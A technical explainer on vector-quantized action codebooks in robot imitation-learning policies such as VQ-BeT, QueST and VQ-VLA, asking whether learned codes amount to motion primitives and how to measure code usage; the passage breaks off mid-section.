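# Interpreting vector-quantized action codebooks as learned motion primitives

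## How a robot policy gets a codebook of actions

An action codebook is a finite list of vectors, called codes, each of which stands for a short stretch of robot movement. A robot policy is the program that maps what a robot observes (camera images, joint positions, perhaps an instruction in words) to what it does next. Many policies output the next movement directly as numbers, such as how far to move forward, how much to rotate the wrist, and whether to close the gripper. A policy with a codebook instead outputs the index of a code, such as 11 in a list of 16, and a decoder network turns that code into numbers that the motors can follow.

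People who build such policies often call the codes skills or motion primitives. *QueST* (Mete, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses "temporal action abstractions", "motion primitives" and "skills" interchangeably to mean a low-dimensional representation of an action sequence. By that definition, a code counts as a skill because it compresses movement. Most readers will expect a skill to be something a person could point to in a video, such as a reach or a grasp. Whether a particular codebook contains such skills is an empirical question, and it helps to know first how the codes are produced.

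### Why averaging goes wrong

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of people doing the task, often by steering the robot remotely. In the simplest version, behavioral cloning, each recording provides pairs of an observation o and the action a that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy π to minimize the squared error ‖a − π(o)‖² over all pairs. This works when demonstrators do roughly the same thing in the same situation.

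Now suppose an obstacle is in the way, and half the demonstrators steer left (−1) while half steer right (+1). If the policy outputs p, its expected squared error is ½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)² = p² + 1, which is smallest at p = 0. The policy that minimizes this error drives straight at the obstacle, which no demonstrator did. Data with several distinct good actions for the same observation is called multimodal.

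In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) built almost exactly this case, with two hundred demonstrations of a point travelling around a block. The policy they trained on squared error learned to output the zero action. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found the same failure on four synthetic navigation tasks, where regression followed the invalid average path and never succeeded. On a physical surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, their regression policy averaged the two and scored 0%.

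The policy can avoid this problem by choosing from a fixed set of options. The network outputs a probability for each option, and the robot samples one. Left and right can then each get a probability of one half, while straight ahead gets almost none because nobody demonstrated it. But robot actions are continuous, so somebody has to supply the options.

### Behavior Transformers and k-means

Shafiullah and colleagues took the options from the data. They ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, over all the actions in the demonstrations, which gives k centres A₁, …, Aₖ. Every recorded action a then splits into the index j of its nearest centre and a leftover, a − Aⱼ. A transformer (the network architecture behind language models) reads the recent observations and predicts probabilities over the k indices. A second output, the offset head, predicts a leftover for every centre, and during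 training only the leftover for the correct centre counts towards the loss. At run time the policy samples an index j and outputs

â = Aⱼ + offsetⱼ(o).

The index settles which kind of action the robot takes, and the offset restores the precision that rounding to a centre threw away.

In a simulated task with two blocks to push into two squares in either order, the Behavior Transformer placed both blocks in 71% of rollouts, and none of the six baselines did so in any rollout. In a driving simulator where the demonstrators had split evenly between turning left and turning right, it turned left 34% of the time and right 64%. A simple regression network turned right 98% of the time and never turned left. Those runs still counted as successes because either route led to the destination.

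The ablations are more informative than the headline results for interpreting the bins. Removing the binning cut success on the block task to a quarter of its former level. Removing the offsets lowered performance by 5 or 6% on two tasks and by 22% on the third, a simulated kitchen with the largest action space. But replacing the k-means centres with a uniform quantization of the actions kept between 90 and 96% of the performance. Most of the benefit apparently came from having discrete options at all, and comparatively little from the location of the centres, so a bin can be useful to a policy even if it doesn't correspond to a natural kind of movement.

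Later work has also weakened the averaging story as an account of why such policies do well on the usual benchmarks. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared regression with flow policies, which generate actions by gradually transforming random noise, and gave both the same network architectures. Across 28 benchmarks regression kept up almost everywhere, and the gaps that remained were on tasks that demand high precision. At a perfectly symmetric position in Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and could go round either side, all the flow policy's samples went to one side. Pan and colleagues did not test codebook policies, so their result does not carry over directly. The estimates by Datres and colleagues concern the data itself and do carry over. They clustered the actions that follow similar observations and counted the clusters, a method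 that recovered the true counts on their synthetic tasks (2, 4, and about 16 for the two hardest). On robot benchmarks, with chunks of 30 steps, they got these averages:

| Dataset | Estimated distinct actions per observation |
|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.005 |
| LIBERO | 1.027 |
| Meta-World | 1.067 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.164 |
| Kitchen | 1.231 |
| Tissue grasping (physical robot) | 2.267 |

The first five of these are benchmarks on which researchers have demonstrated codebook policies. An average near one still allows for a few real choices, such as when the robot commits to one block or the other. For most observations, though, there is only one thing to do, so a code mainly distinguishes what the robot does in different situations. A code could therefore well track where the arm is in the task without representing a choice between strategies.

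### From clustered actions to a learned codebook

In *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe limits of k-means and propose VQ-BeT, a successor to the Behavior Transformer. Too few centres put different actions in the same bin, where the averaging problem returns, while too many split one kind of action across several bins. These problems get worse when the policy predicts action chunks, which are short runs of consecutive actions treated as one unit. Ten steps of a seven-number action make a vector of 70 strongly correlated numbers. K-means compares these vectors by Euclidean distance, so two identical reaches that start a few steps apart can be far from each other. K-means also supplies no gradients, so a network cannot learn a better space for the clustering as it trains.

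A learned codebook moves the clustering into a space that a network shapes. Training takes two stages.

In stage one, an action tokenizer learns to compress and restore action chunks. Its encoder turns a chunk into a latent vector (a shorter internal description), its quantizer rounds that vector to codes, and its decoder turns the codes back into a chunk. In VQ-BeT and QueST, the tokenizer receives only actions, without images or instructions. Mete and colleagues chose this so that the codes would capture motion regardless of scene or task.

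The second stage trains the policy. The frozen encoder labels every action chunk in the demonstrations with its codes, and a transformer learns to predict those codes from the observations. When the robot runs, the transformer predicts codes from the current observations, the decoder converts the vectors for those codes into actions, and the robot executes them. VQ-BeT also adds a continuous offset to the decoded action, as its predecessor did.

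The two-stage order comes from image and speech generation. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the vector-quantized autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, and trained the model that predicts codes only after the autoencoder had finished training. Robotics still uses this two-stage approach. *FASTer* (2025) pairs a tokenizer of this type with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model that already handles images and text. Learned codes are one option among many, though. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes eight kinds of intermediate output in such policies, including learned latent representations, plain-language plans, program code and goal images.

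Chunks are assigned to codes before the policy receives any task descriptions, so any match between codes and tasks has to come from regularities in the movements. No term in the training objective rewards a code for making sense to a person. Evaluation has not tested for this either. According to *ActionCodec* (2026), researchers have judged vector-quantized tokenizers by how faithfully they reproduce their input. As an exception to freezing the tokenizer, Mete and colleagues also retrain the decoder when they adapt QueST to a new task from five demonstrations. This improves results, but the same codes can then produce somewhat different movements.

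### Rounding a vector to a code

Write a for an action chunk, φ for the encoder and ψ for the decoder. The encoder gives a latent vector x = φ(a). The codebook holds K vectors e₁, …, e_K of the same length as x. Vector quantization replaces x with the nearest of them:

z = e_c, where c is the index j that makes ‖x − e_j‖ smallest.

The index c is the code, and ψ(z) is the restored chunk.

This rounding step has no useful gradient, because a small change in x usually leaves c as it was. Van den Oord and colleagues got around the problem with the straight-through estimator: during training they copied the gradient at z back to x unchanged, as if no rounding had happened. The loss for one chunk, in the form that suits robot actions, has three terms:

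L = ‖a − ψ(z)‖₁ + ‖sg(x) − e_c‖² + β‖x − sg(e_c)‖².

Here ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute errors over all numbers in the chunk, and sg is the stop-gradient, which leaves a value unchanged but blocks the training signal from passing through it. The reconstruction loss ‖a − ψ(z)‖₁ trains the encoder and decoder to reconstruct the chunk. The codebook loss ‖sg(x) − e_c‖² treats x as fixed and moves the chosen codebook vector towards it. The commitment loss ‖x − sg(e_c)‖² treats the codebook as fixed and moves x towards the chosen vector, which stops the encoder's outputs from drifting away faster than the codebook can follow. β sets the strength of the commitment loss. Van den Oord and colleagues used 0.25 and found little difference between 0.1 and 2. VQ-BeT uses 1 and, instead of using the codebook loss, sets each codebook vector to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

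Either way, each codebook vector ends up near the mean of the latent vectors assigned to it, like a k-means centre. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the fitting as K-means-like.

A decoder that receives only z must give the same output for every chunk that shares that z. Under an absolute-error loss, the best output is the median of those chunks, taken separately for each number. So a decoded code is a typical movement for its group. If the group mixes two unlike movements, the output can be a blend that matches neither, as in the example of the driver and the obstacle.

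One codebook vector is a crude description of a whole chunk. Residual quantization refines it in layers, each with its own codebook. The first layer rounds x to z₁. The second rounds the remaining error, x − z₁, to z₂, the third rounds x − z₁ − z₂, and so on through N layers. The decoder receives the sum

z = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N.

If x = (2.3, 0.9) and the nearest first-layer vector is (2, 1), the error is (0.3, −0.1). If the second-layer vector nearest to that error is (0.25, 0), adding the two vectors gives z = (2.25, 1), which is closer to x than (2, 1). Two layers of 16 vectors each give 16² = 256 code combinations from 32 stored vectors. Lee and colleagues found two layers sufficient. They call the first layer's codes primary and the later ones secondary, on the intuition that the primary code picks a coarse group and the secondary code fills in detail.

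QueST takes another route, finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, proposed for images. FSQ stores no codebook vectors. The encoder outputs a short vector x with d numbers, typically fewer than ten, and each number xᵢ goes through

zᵢ = round(⌊Lᵢ/2⌋ · tanh(xᵢ)).

Lᵢ is the number of levels allowed in dimension i, ⌊·⌋ rounds down, and tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. With Lᵢ = 5, each result is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. An even number of levels needs a slightly shifted formula. The codes are all the points of the resulting grid, so there are L₁ × L₂ × … × L_d of them. Three dimensions with three levels each make 27 codes, and four dimensions with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels make 1,000. With three levels per dimension, the vector (0.2, −1.5, 0.9) becomes (0, −1, 1). Gradients again pass straight through the rounding.

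FSQ needs no codebook or commitment loss because its grid is fixed. Mentzer and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid codebook collapse, in which most inputs are assigned to a few codes. But FSQ also produced images about as good as those from a learned codebook, and they take this as a reason to doubt the common view that learned codes are semantically meaningful. Similarly, uniform quantization nearly matched k-means in the Behavior Transformer. In both cases, the arrangement of the codes mattered less than one might expect, with the surrounding networks free to adapt.

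### What a motion primitive used to be

The term "motion primitive" is much older than these codebooks. In robotics, it meant a unit of movement that an engineer could call up and adjust. One well-known version, the dynamic movement primitive, models a movement as a damped spring that pulls the hand towards a goal, plus a learned force that bends the path and fades out as the movement ends. An engineer can change the goal to make the same primitive reach somewhere else with a similar style of motion, or change the time constant to make it run faster or slower.

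Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward, has a related idea called an option, which Richard Sutton and colleagues formalised in 1999. An option consists of the set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. For example, an option for opening a drawer may start when the gripper is near the handle, and it stops when the drawer is open, however many steps that takes. Lee and colleagues mention options and handcrafted primitives as forerunners of their work, but note that options can be hard to learn from data and that handcrafted primitives may not scale well to different tasks.

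A code lacks most of these features. Its duration is set by the designer's chosen chunk length, and it has no adjustable goal and no condition for starting or stopping. Mete and colleagues want QueST to recover some of the flexibility of older primitives. Their motivating example is lifting a pot onto a stove, which involves reaching for the pot, grasping it, lifting it, reaching the stove and placing it. These steps take different amounts of time, so QueST describes a chunk with a sequence of codes in the hope of accommodating primitives of varying length. The example illustrates the purpose of the design, but it isn't evidence that the learned sequences divide a pot-lifting demonstration into these steps.

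### Four claims in one sentence

"This code is a motion primitive" sounds like a single statement. It can mean at least four things:

- People who see the decoded movement agree on a name for it.
- The code covers one motion segment, a stretch between two points at which the kind of movement changes.
- The code recurs across tasks and means the same in each.
- The policy acts through the code, so that a different code would produce a correspondingly different movement.

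One of these can easily hold without the others. Everyone may agree that a code shows a closing gripper, even though its fixed-length chunk begins halfway through the reach and continues into the lift. A code for "up five centimetres" may recur in twenty tasks, lifting a pot in one and backing away from a drawer in another, so anyone who claims it has a shared meaning has to say whether they mean the motion or its role. A code may also have a fitting name while a large offset, computed from the camera image, determines much of the robot's movement.

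Evidence for one claim about codes may not support another. Mete and colleagues report that QueST beats the next best method by 14% when learning new tasks from a few demonstrations, and they attribute this to shareable skills. They may be right, but a tokenizer that only compresses movement well might also help with new tasks, even if no single code kept its meaning. Mete and colleagues also write that "individual codes do not represent anything meaningful" and place the meaning in the sequence, citing the FSQ study of images. In that study, Mentzer and colleagues filled whole images with a single repeated code and stitched together the codes of different photographs. They found no sign that a particular code stood for a fixed visual concept, whether the codebook was learned or a grid. This is a good reason for caution about robot codes, but the study did not test them.

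Each of the four claims needs its own test. To test the names, researchers ask several people to label decoded codes independently, then measure how often the labels agree. To test the segments, they compare them with boundaries that annotators marked without seeing the codes. To test recurrence, they compare the motion and its role across chunks that share a code in different tasks. The claim about control is the only one that recorded demonstrations cannot settle, because testing it requires changing the code while the policy runs and observing what the robot does.

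## What a single code stands for in VQ-BeT, QueST and VQ-VLA

Before running any of these tests, a researcher has to decide what to label, time or swap. A single code is usually too little, because the decoder needs several codes to output a movement. VQ-BeT's decoder needs two, one from each residual layer, and QueST's needs a sequence of eight. *VQ-VLA*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, adds a residual codebook for actions to OpenVLA, an existing vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. VQ-VLA's decoder needs four codes.

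| | VQ-BeT | QueST | VQ-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per chunk | 1, 5, 6 or 10 | 32 | 5 |
| Codes per chunk | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Residual layers | 2 | None | 4 |
| Codebook size | 8 to 16 per layer | 1,000, on a fixed grid | 256 per layer |
| Possible combinations or sequences | 64 to 256 | 10²⁴ | About 4.3 billion |
| What the decoder receives | Sum of the two code vectors | All eight codes, in order | Sum of the four code vectors |
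| Correction after decoding | Offset computed from the observations | None | None |

QueST encodes less detail per action than VQ-VLA, although it has far more possible code sequences. The per-action comparison makes more sense because one QueST sequence covers 32 actions, while one VQ-VLA sequence covers five. Picking one of 256 codes takes eight yes-or-no choices, or 8 bits, since 2⁸ = 256. VQ-VLA's four codes therefore hold 32 bits for five actions, or 6.4 bits per action. QueST's eight codes hold 8 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 80 bits for 32 actions, or 2.5 bits per action.

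These are upper limits, because a tokenizer that leaves some codes unused conveys less, but they are still a rough guide. Each combination of codes has to cover many slightly different movements, much as a category does, when there are few bits per action, but with many bits it can fit one movement so closely that it hardly ever recurs.

### VQ-BeT codes often stand for a single action

Lee and colleagues designed VQ-BeT to encode either single actions or chunks, and they chose the length separately for each task. Their settings, with the bits per action worked out from them, were:

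| Setting | Actions per chunk | Codes per layer | Combinations | Bits per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 16 | 256 | 8 |
| Ant | 1 | 10 | 100 | 6.6 |
| BlockPush | 1 | 8 | 64 | 6 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 10 | 16 | 256 | 0.8 |
| Push-T | 5 | 16 | 256 | 1.6 |
| nuScenes (driving) | 6 | 10 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Physical robot | 1 | 8, 10 or 16 | 64, 100 or 256 | 6 to 8 |

In four of the seven settings, the encoder receives one action at a time, so the codes are clusters of single actions rather than movements over time. In BlockPush, where a simulated arm pushes two blocks into two squares, an action is two numbers, the distances to move in x and y. The tokenizer sorts these actions into at most 64 groups, and each code combination decodes to one short step across the table. The step alone is not enough to tell whether the arm is pushing a block or moving through empty space.

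A push takes many time steps, and the transformer produces it by choosing a new combination of codes at each step. If the policy has learned anything like a push, the transformer is the place to look for it. Its input covers the last three observations in BlockPush and the last hundred in Ant, a task with a walking robot.

This limits which of the four claims one can sensibly test. People may well agree on a name for a single step, such as "left" or "close the gripper", but the name describes a command, not a skill. A single step also can't span a motion segment, so any comparison with segments has to use runs of codes.

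Lee and colleagues used single actions for practical reasons. Performance suffered when they tried chunks where the task allowed it, and VQ-BeT was fast enough to predict a new action at every step. Their physical robot also moved imprecisely. With diffusion policy, a competing method that generates actions from noise, the robot failed all 30 trials when it executed three predicted actions at a time and succeeded in 47 of 60 when it executed one.

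The other three settings are better candidates for motion primitives. In UR3 BlockPush, a combination covers ten consecutive actions, which is long enough for the arm to start, turn or stop. But with only 0.8 bits per action, each combination has to stand for a broad group of movements. In nuScenes, a combination covers a car's next six positions, which form a short route.

Even for a single task, a paper's results may not all describe the same codebook. Lee and colleagues' plot of decoded BlockPush codes shows 12 primary codes and 144 combinations, but their settings list eight codes per layer for that task, so the plotted codebook may not be the one behind their scores. When Mete and colleagues compared QueST with VQ-BeT on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, they gave VQ-BeT 32 codes per layer and tried chunks of 1, 5 and 32 actions. Chunks of five worked best. A claim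 about "VQ-BeT's codes" can therefore concern one action or several, depending on whose version it refers to.

### QueST spreads a motion over eight codes

QueST's encoder begins with three convolutional layers, which slide a small window along the chunk and combine the actions inside it. Two of these layers move the window two steps at a time, shortening the sequence from 32 positions to 16 and then to 8. Attention layers then let each of the eight positions use information from earlier ones, and FSQ rounds each result to a code. Both kinds of layer are causal, so a position can use earlier actions but not later ones.

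Mete and colleagues use the 1,000-code grid with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, so there are 1,000⁸ = 10²⁴ possible eight-code sequences. The LIBERO-90 training set has 50 demonstrations for each of 90 tasks, or 4,500 demonstrations. Even if each one yielded 1,000 overlapping chunks, there would be only 4.5 million chunks, far fewer than the number of possible sequences.

A researcher can print all 64 of VQ-BeT's BlockPush combinations on one page, but QueST has too many possible sequences to list this way, and many of those in the data may appear only once. Anyone studying recurring sequences therefore has to decide which ones are similar enough to group together, and that decision will affect the findings.

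Mete and colleagues call each of the eight codes in a sequence a "skill token", although they attribute meaning to the sequence as a whole. The term is accurate if it means that the tokens together represent a skill, as letters together spell a word, but misleading if readers take each token to be a skill.

QueST's experiments bear indirectly on whether a single code could have its own meaning. QueST's decoder lets every reconstructed action draw on all eight codes. Mete and colleagues also trained a version whose decoder mirrors the encoder's convolutions, which they say stops it from attending to all the codes. With this decoder, success fell from 88.6 to 86.3% on LIBERO-90 and from 68.8 to 45.4% on new tasks with five demonstrations each.

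So a decoder that uses the codes more locally did nearly as well on familiar tasks. This suggests that if individual codes in QueST do lack meaning, the cause could be QueST's decoder, and the same need not be true of action codes in general. It doesn't show that the codes in that version had meanings of their own.

A more direct check needs only the tokenizer. A researcher can take a sequence from the data, replace one of its eight codes, decode both versions and compare the movements. If the same replacement changes the same few actions in the same way across many sequences, that code has a meaning of its own. If the change depends on the other seven codes, Mete and colleagues are right.

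The causal encoder does guarantee that chunks that start with the same actions get the same codes for those actions, because no code can depend on later actions. Mete and colleagues give the example of a point that traces a semicircle and then either completes the circle or bends the other way into an S. Both chunks get the same codes for the semicircle. They use this example to explain why success dropped from 88.6 to 82.0% on LIBERO-90 and from 68.8 to 58.8% on new tasks when they let the encoder use later actions.

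However, the guarantee covers only movements at the start of a chunk. If the semicircle comes in the second half, its codes can also depend on the point's earlier movement. The same code may therefore stand for different movements in the first and sixth positions, so comparing codes within one position is safer.

QueST's settings also limit what we can learn about behaviour from a decoded sequence. Each sequence contains 32 actions, but the robot executes only the first 8 before the policy predicts a new sequence. Two sequences that differ only after the eighth action therefore give the robot identical commands, and a plot of all 32 actions mostly shows movement that never happens.

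Success on LIBERO changed by less than 1% with chunks of 16, 48 or 64 actions instead of 32, so performance is no reason to think that 32 actions is the natural length of a skill.

### VQ-VLA codes cover a quarter of a second

In VQ-VLA, Wang and colleagues encode five actions at a time. Their physical robot, a Franka arm, runs at 20 actions per second, so one code combination covers a quarter of a second. A reach or a grasp would normally take many combinations. The four layers of 256 codes allow 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Like the tokenizers of VQ-BeT and QueST, this one takes only actions as input, though its encoder also uses markers for each number's time step and type (position, angle or gripper state).

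Wang and colleagues write that their scheme keeps the tokens "interpretable" across layers, by which they mean that a token's number shows which layer it belongs to. Each layer's codes are numbered from 0 to 255, and the language model predicts the codes of all four layers as tokens from one vocabulary, so token 44 could otherwise refer to four unrelated vectors. They therefore add 256 to the numbers of the second layer, 512 to those of the third and 768 to those of the fourth. Token 300, for example, is always code 44 of the second layer. The numbering does not show whether anyone could recognize a token as a particular movement.

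A code number also means nothing outside the trained tokenizer that produced it. Wang and colleagues trained several tokenizers on different datasets. With a tokenizer trained only on ManiSkill, a set of simulated tasks, VQ-VLA succeeded in 14.38% of LIBERO-90 trials. When they added data from RLBench, another simulator, the figure rose to 80.98%. The first tokenizer apparently couldn't represent many of the movements that LIBERO requires, although you couldn't tell this from its architecture. Claims about codes should therefore specify the trained tokenizer as well as the design.

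What a code stands for also depends on whether actions are absolute poses or displacements. On the physical robot, an action is the position and orientation that the gripper should reach, so a decoded chunk is a list of poses. Lifting a cup on the left side of the table and lifting one on the right are the same motion, but they pass through different poses and so would normally need different codes. BlockPush actions are displacements, so the same code can move the arm left from anywhere. A code that recurs across tasks is therefore more likely to be a repeated movement if actions are displacements, and a return to the same place if they are absolute poses.

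### When a combination has one fixed motion

In all three policies, the decoder receives only codes, so after training, each full set of codes always decodes to the same motion. A researcher can therefore compile a dictionary by decoding each combination once and recording the result. Each entry is for a complete combination or sequence. A single QueST code has no entry because its effect can depend on the other seven codes.

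The training loss affects how clean an entry looks. VQ-BeT and QueST decode to a chunk near the median of the group, while VQ-VLA, which minimizes squared error, decodes to one near the mean. Suppose ten chunks share a combination, and the gripper closes (−1) in six of them and opens (+1) in four. The median is −1, an ordinary closing command, but the mean is (−6 + 4)/10 = −0.2, a command that no demonstrator gave. An intermediate gripper command in a decoded VQ-VLA chunk can therefore reveal a group that mixes different movements, whereas VQ-BeT and QueST can decode such a group to an ordinary open or close command that hides the mixture.

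The motion in the dictionary may also differ from what the robot does. VQ-BeT adds its offset after decoding, so the same combination of codes can lead to different commands in different situations. QueST has no such correction, but its dictionary changes when Mete and colleagues retrain the decoder for a new task. Retraining raised success only from 66.0 to 68.8%, with standard errors of 3.6 and 1.7 points, so someone who wants to interpret the codes can keep the decoder frozen with little loss in performance.

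### Decoders that also receive the scene

If the decoder also receives the current observation s, its output becomes ψ(z, s), and one combination can produce a different motion in every situation. Its dictionary entry would have to be a rule, such as "move towards whatever is in front of the gripper". Such a rule is closer in one respect to a traditional motion primitive, which an engineer could aim at a new goal. But the rule is harder to check, because a researcher has to decode each combination in many situations to see what stays the same.

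Whether this helps the policy seems to depend on what the decoder receives. In image processing, Mentzer and colleagues describe a system called UViM whose decoder can optionally receive the input picture along with the codes, which its developers found useful for some tasks. Mete and colleagues tried the equivalent in QueST and gave the decoder the observations, which include camera images and the robot's own joint readings. The results got worse:

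| | Codes only | Codes and observations |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 88.6% ± 0.4 | 81.9% ± 1.1 |
| New tasks, five demonstrations each | 68.8% ± 1.7 | 61.3% ± 2.2 |

They had expected the codes to determine the rough movement and the observations to refine it. They explain the drop by suggesting that the decoder may have relied too much on the observations, in which case training would have done less to push the encoder to put useful information into the codes. They add that SPiRL, an earlier method for learning skills, had a similar problem with a decoder that received the robot's state.

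This explanation is plausible for LIBERO, where Datres and colleagues estimate that most observations allow only one action. A decoder with access to the camera could often reconstruct the movement with little help from the codes. The codes would then carry less information about the motion, and we would learn less by naming them. But Mete and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. One could test it by holding the observation constant, swapping the codes and measuring how much the decoded motion changes.

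By contrast, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, give their decoder the robot's joint angles, but no camera images. They argue that the same small displacement can secure a bottle from one grasp position and fail from another, so a tokenizer that gives both cases the same code loses an important distinction. They also point out that a decoder without the robot's state can produce only as many motions as it has codes or combinations of codes.

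The tokenizer has two versions. In Method A, the encoder and decoder attend directly to the joint state. In Method B, a small network turns the joint state into a scaling factor w for each dimension of the action. The tokenizer divides the action by w, encodes and decodes the result, and then multiplies the output by w. If a code decodes to 0.5 in the forward direction, the arm moves forward by 0.1 in a posture where w is 0.2, and by 0.4 in one where w is 0.8.

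Jiang and colleagues therefore describe a code in Method B as a class of actions whose scale depends on the state. The state can also change the direction, since each dimension has its own factor. With factors of 0.1 and 0.9, a diagonal step of (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 0.9), which points almost entirely along the second axis.

They tested the tokenizers on 12 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 100 attempts per task. Method B reached an average success rate of 0.56, against 0.29 for a residual tokenizer like VQ-VLA's. They also ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot without further training, and Method B succeeded in 20 of 60 attempts and the residual tokenizer in 9.

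It would be easy to credit the joint state with this whole improvement. But Jiang and colleagues also tested their own tokenizer without the state, and it already did much better than the residual one. They let the policy predict its codes either one after another or all at once:

| Tokenizer | Codes one after another | Codes all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Without joint state | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Method A | 0.55 | 0.52 |
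| Method B | 0.56 | 0.56 |

When the policy predicts codes one after another, the state accounts for only 5 of the 27 points between 0.29 and 0.56. The other 22 come from other differences between the tokenizers. The state helps more when the policy predicts all codes at once, where Method B gains 13 points. These averages have no error bars, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only small datasets.

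The two results are compatible because the decoders received different information. A camera image shows where the bottle is and often what the robot should do next. Joint angles show only the arm's posture, so a decoder that receives them still depends on the codes for where to go. Method A is the closer parallel to QueST's experiment because attention doesn't restrict how the decoder uses the extra input, and Method A still improved when given the joint state. This suggests that the images are the more likely cause of QueST's drop, although the benchmarks and tokenizers also differ.

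Using the joint state makes codes harder to interpret, even where it improves success. Jiang and colleagues picked four nearly identical chunks from a hammering task, with cosine similarities to the first above 0.998. Their tokenizer gave all four the same codes without the joint state, but different codes with it. They present this as finer tokenization, and it may well be for control. But it means that nearly identical movements can have different codes, while the same code can produce different movements in different postures. A label such as "swing down" would therefore be incomplete unless it also specified the postures in which it applies.

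## Finding out which codes are in use

A decoder turns any code into a movement, even if no chunk in the demonstrations is assigned that code. In some codebooks, most codes never occur. Someone who decodes a whole codebook and names the results may therefore name movements that nobody demonstrated and the robot never makes. Counting how often each code occurs guards against this and requires only the trained tokenizer and some data.

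### How a codebook collapses

Vector quantization updates only the codes it selects. The reconstruction loss keeps changing the encoder, so its outputs drift to new parts of the latent space. The selected codes move with the outputs, while the others stay where they are.

Suppose the latent space is a number line with codes at −1, 1 and 6, and all the encoder's outputs lie between −2 and 2. The boundary between the codes at 1 and 6 is at 3.5, so no output rounds to 6. The code at 6 is dead, and no term in the loss can move it. The codebook loss adjusts only the codes at −1 and 1, and the commitment loss pulls the outputs towards those two codes. If the encoder then shifts all its outputs left by 2, the two codes follow to about −3 and −1, but the third stays at 6. The distance from the closest output to the boundary grows from 1.5 to 2.5.

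Zeng and Shi (2026), in *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook*, describe this reliance on matched pairs of outputs and codes as a root cause of collapse. They also found that enlarging a codebook can reduce the number of codes used. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an ordinary vector-quantized tokenizer used 467 codes when it had 1,024 available, but only 280 when it had 10,240.

### Utilization and perplexity

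Researchers usually report utilization, the share of codes that occur at least once. Perplexity also reflects how evenly the codes occur. If pᵢ is the share of chunks with code i, then

perplexity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the codes that occur. If M codes occur equally often, the perplexity is M, which is why people read it as the effective number of codes in use.

If one code in a 16-code codebook covers 70% of the chunks, three cover 10% each, and twelve cover none, utilization is 4/16, or 25%. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.94, so the perplexity is e^0.94 ≈ 2.6. This means that usage of the four codes is only as varied as that of 2.6 equally common codes.

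A few stray assignments can inflate utilization. If the dataset has 100,000 chunks and each of the twelve dead codes is assigned one chunk, utilization rises from 25% to 100%, while perplexity stays at about 2.6. It is therefore best to report both numbers or plot the counts. Some papers instead give the entropy in bits, and the perplexity is 2 raised to that number.

### Two full layers can leave most combinations dead

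In a residual codebook, the decoder produces a movement from a combination of codes, one from each layer, so counting code use in each layer separately isn't enough. Suppose there are two layers of 16 codes, and both layers always use the same code number. If the 16 pairs occur equally often, each layer has a utilization of 100% and a perplexity of 16, but 240 of the 256 possible combinations (94%) are dead.

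The perplexity of the combinations is at least as high as that of either layer and at most the product of the two. Two 16-code layers that use all their codes equally often can therefore have anywhere from 16 to 256 effective combinations. Finding the actual number requires counting how often each combination occurs.

Finding the codes in use is easy for VQ-BeT, which has at most 256 combinations. In VQ-VLA and QueST, nearly all the possible combinations or sequences must be unused, because no dataset contains enough chunks to fill them. For VQ-VLA, it would be more useful to count the uses of each of the 256 codes in each layer, and then count the combinations that occur in more than one demonstration. A combination that occurs only once may describe a movement very well, but it is not evidence of a reusable primitive. For QueST, one can count the uses of each code separately at each of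 the eight positions.

### Which data to count on

Counting how often each code occurs in the tokenizer's training data shows which codes were still in use when training ended. The count should use the finished tokenizer, with the encoder and codebook frozen. Counts accumulated during training can hide codebook collapse, because a code that occurs only in the first hour still counts as used.

Demonstrations held out of the tokenizer's training show whether the same codes are also used for new recordings. But in a small sample, some codes can be missing by chance. If 500 chunks are assigned at random to 256 equally likely combinations, about 36 combinations will get none. Zeng and Shi ran into this problem with a dataset of crystal structures. They had divided the training data into 8,192 clusters, and only 7,408 of these occurred in the smaller evaluation set, so they reported the number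 of active codes rather than a utilization rate.

The third place to count codes is in the policy's own rollouts, by recording its predictions. A code that is common in the demonstrations may never be predicted when the robot runs. The policy may also choose combinations that never appear in the demonstrations. In five of the seven settings that Lee and colleagues list for VQ-BeT, the transformer predicts the primary and secondary codes independently of each other. Suppose that in some situation half the demonstrators made a movement with codes (1, 4) and the other half made one with codes (2, 7). A policy that learns these proportions perfectly and samples each layer separately will choose (1, 7) or (2, 4) half the time, although nobody demonstrated either.

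Researchers need evidence from the demonstrations to label a code and counts from rollouts to support a claim about what the robot does with it. Held-out data help with both because they show whether the codes generalize beyond the training recordings.

### A collapsed codebook can still reconstruct well

Zeng and Shi measured usage on DROID, a dataset with 76,000 successful demonstrations by physical robots. They cut the demonstrations into chunks of 50 actions and compared three tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of about 2,000 entries.

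FAST+ has no learned codebook vectors. It converts each dimension of a chunk into frequency coefficients, rounds them, and compresses the result with a ready-made vocabulary of common patterns. The second tokenizer was a vector-quantized autoencoder. Its codes started at k-means centres, which placed every code among the encoder's outputs.

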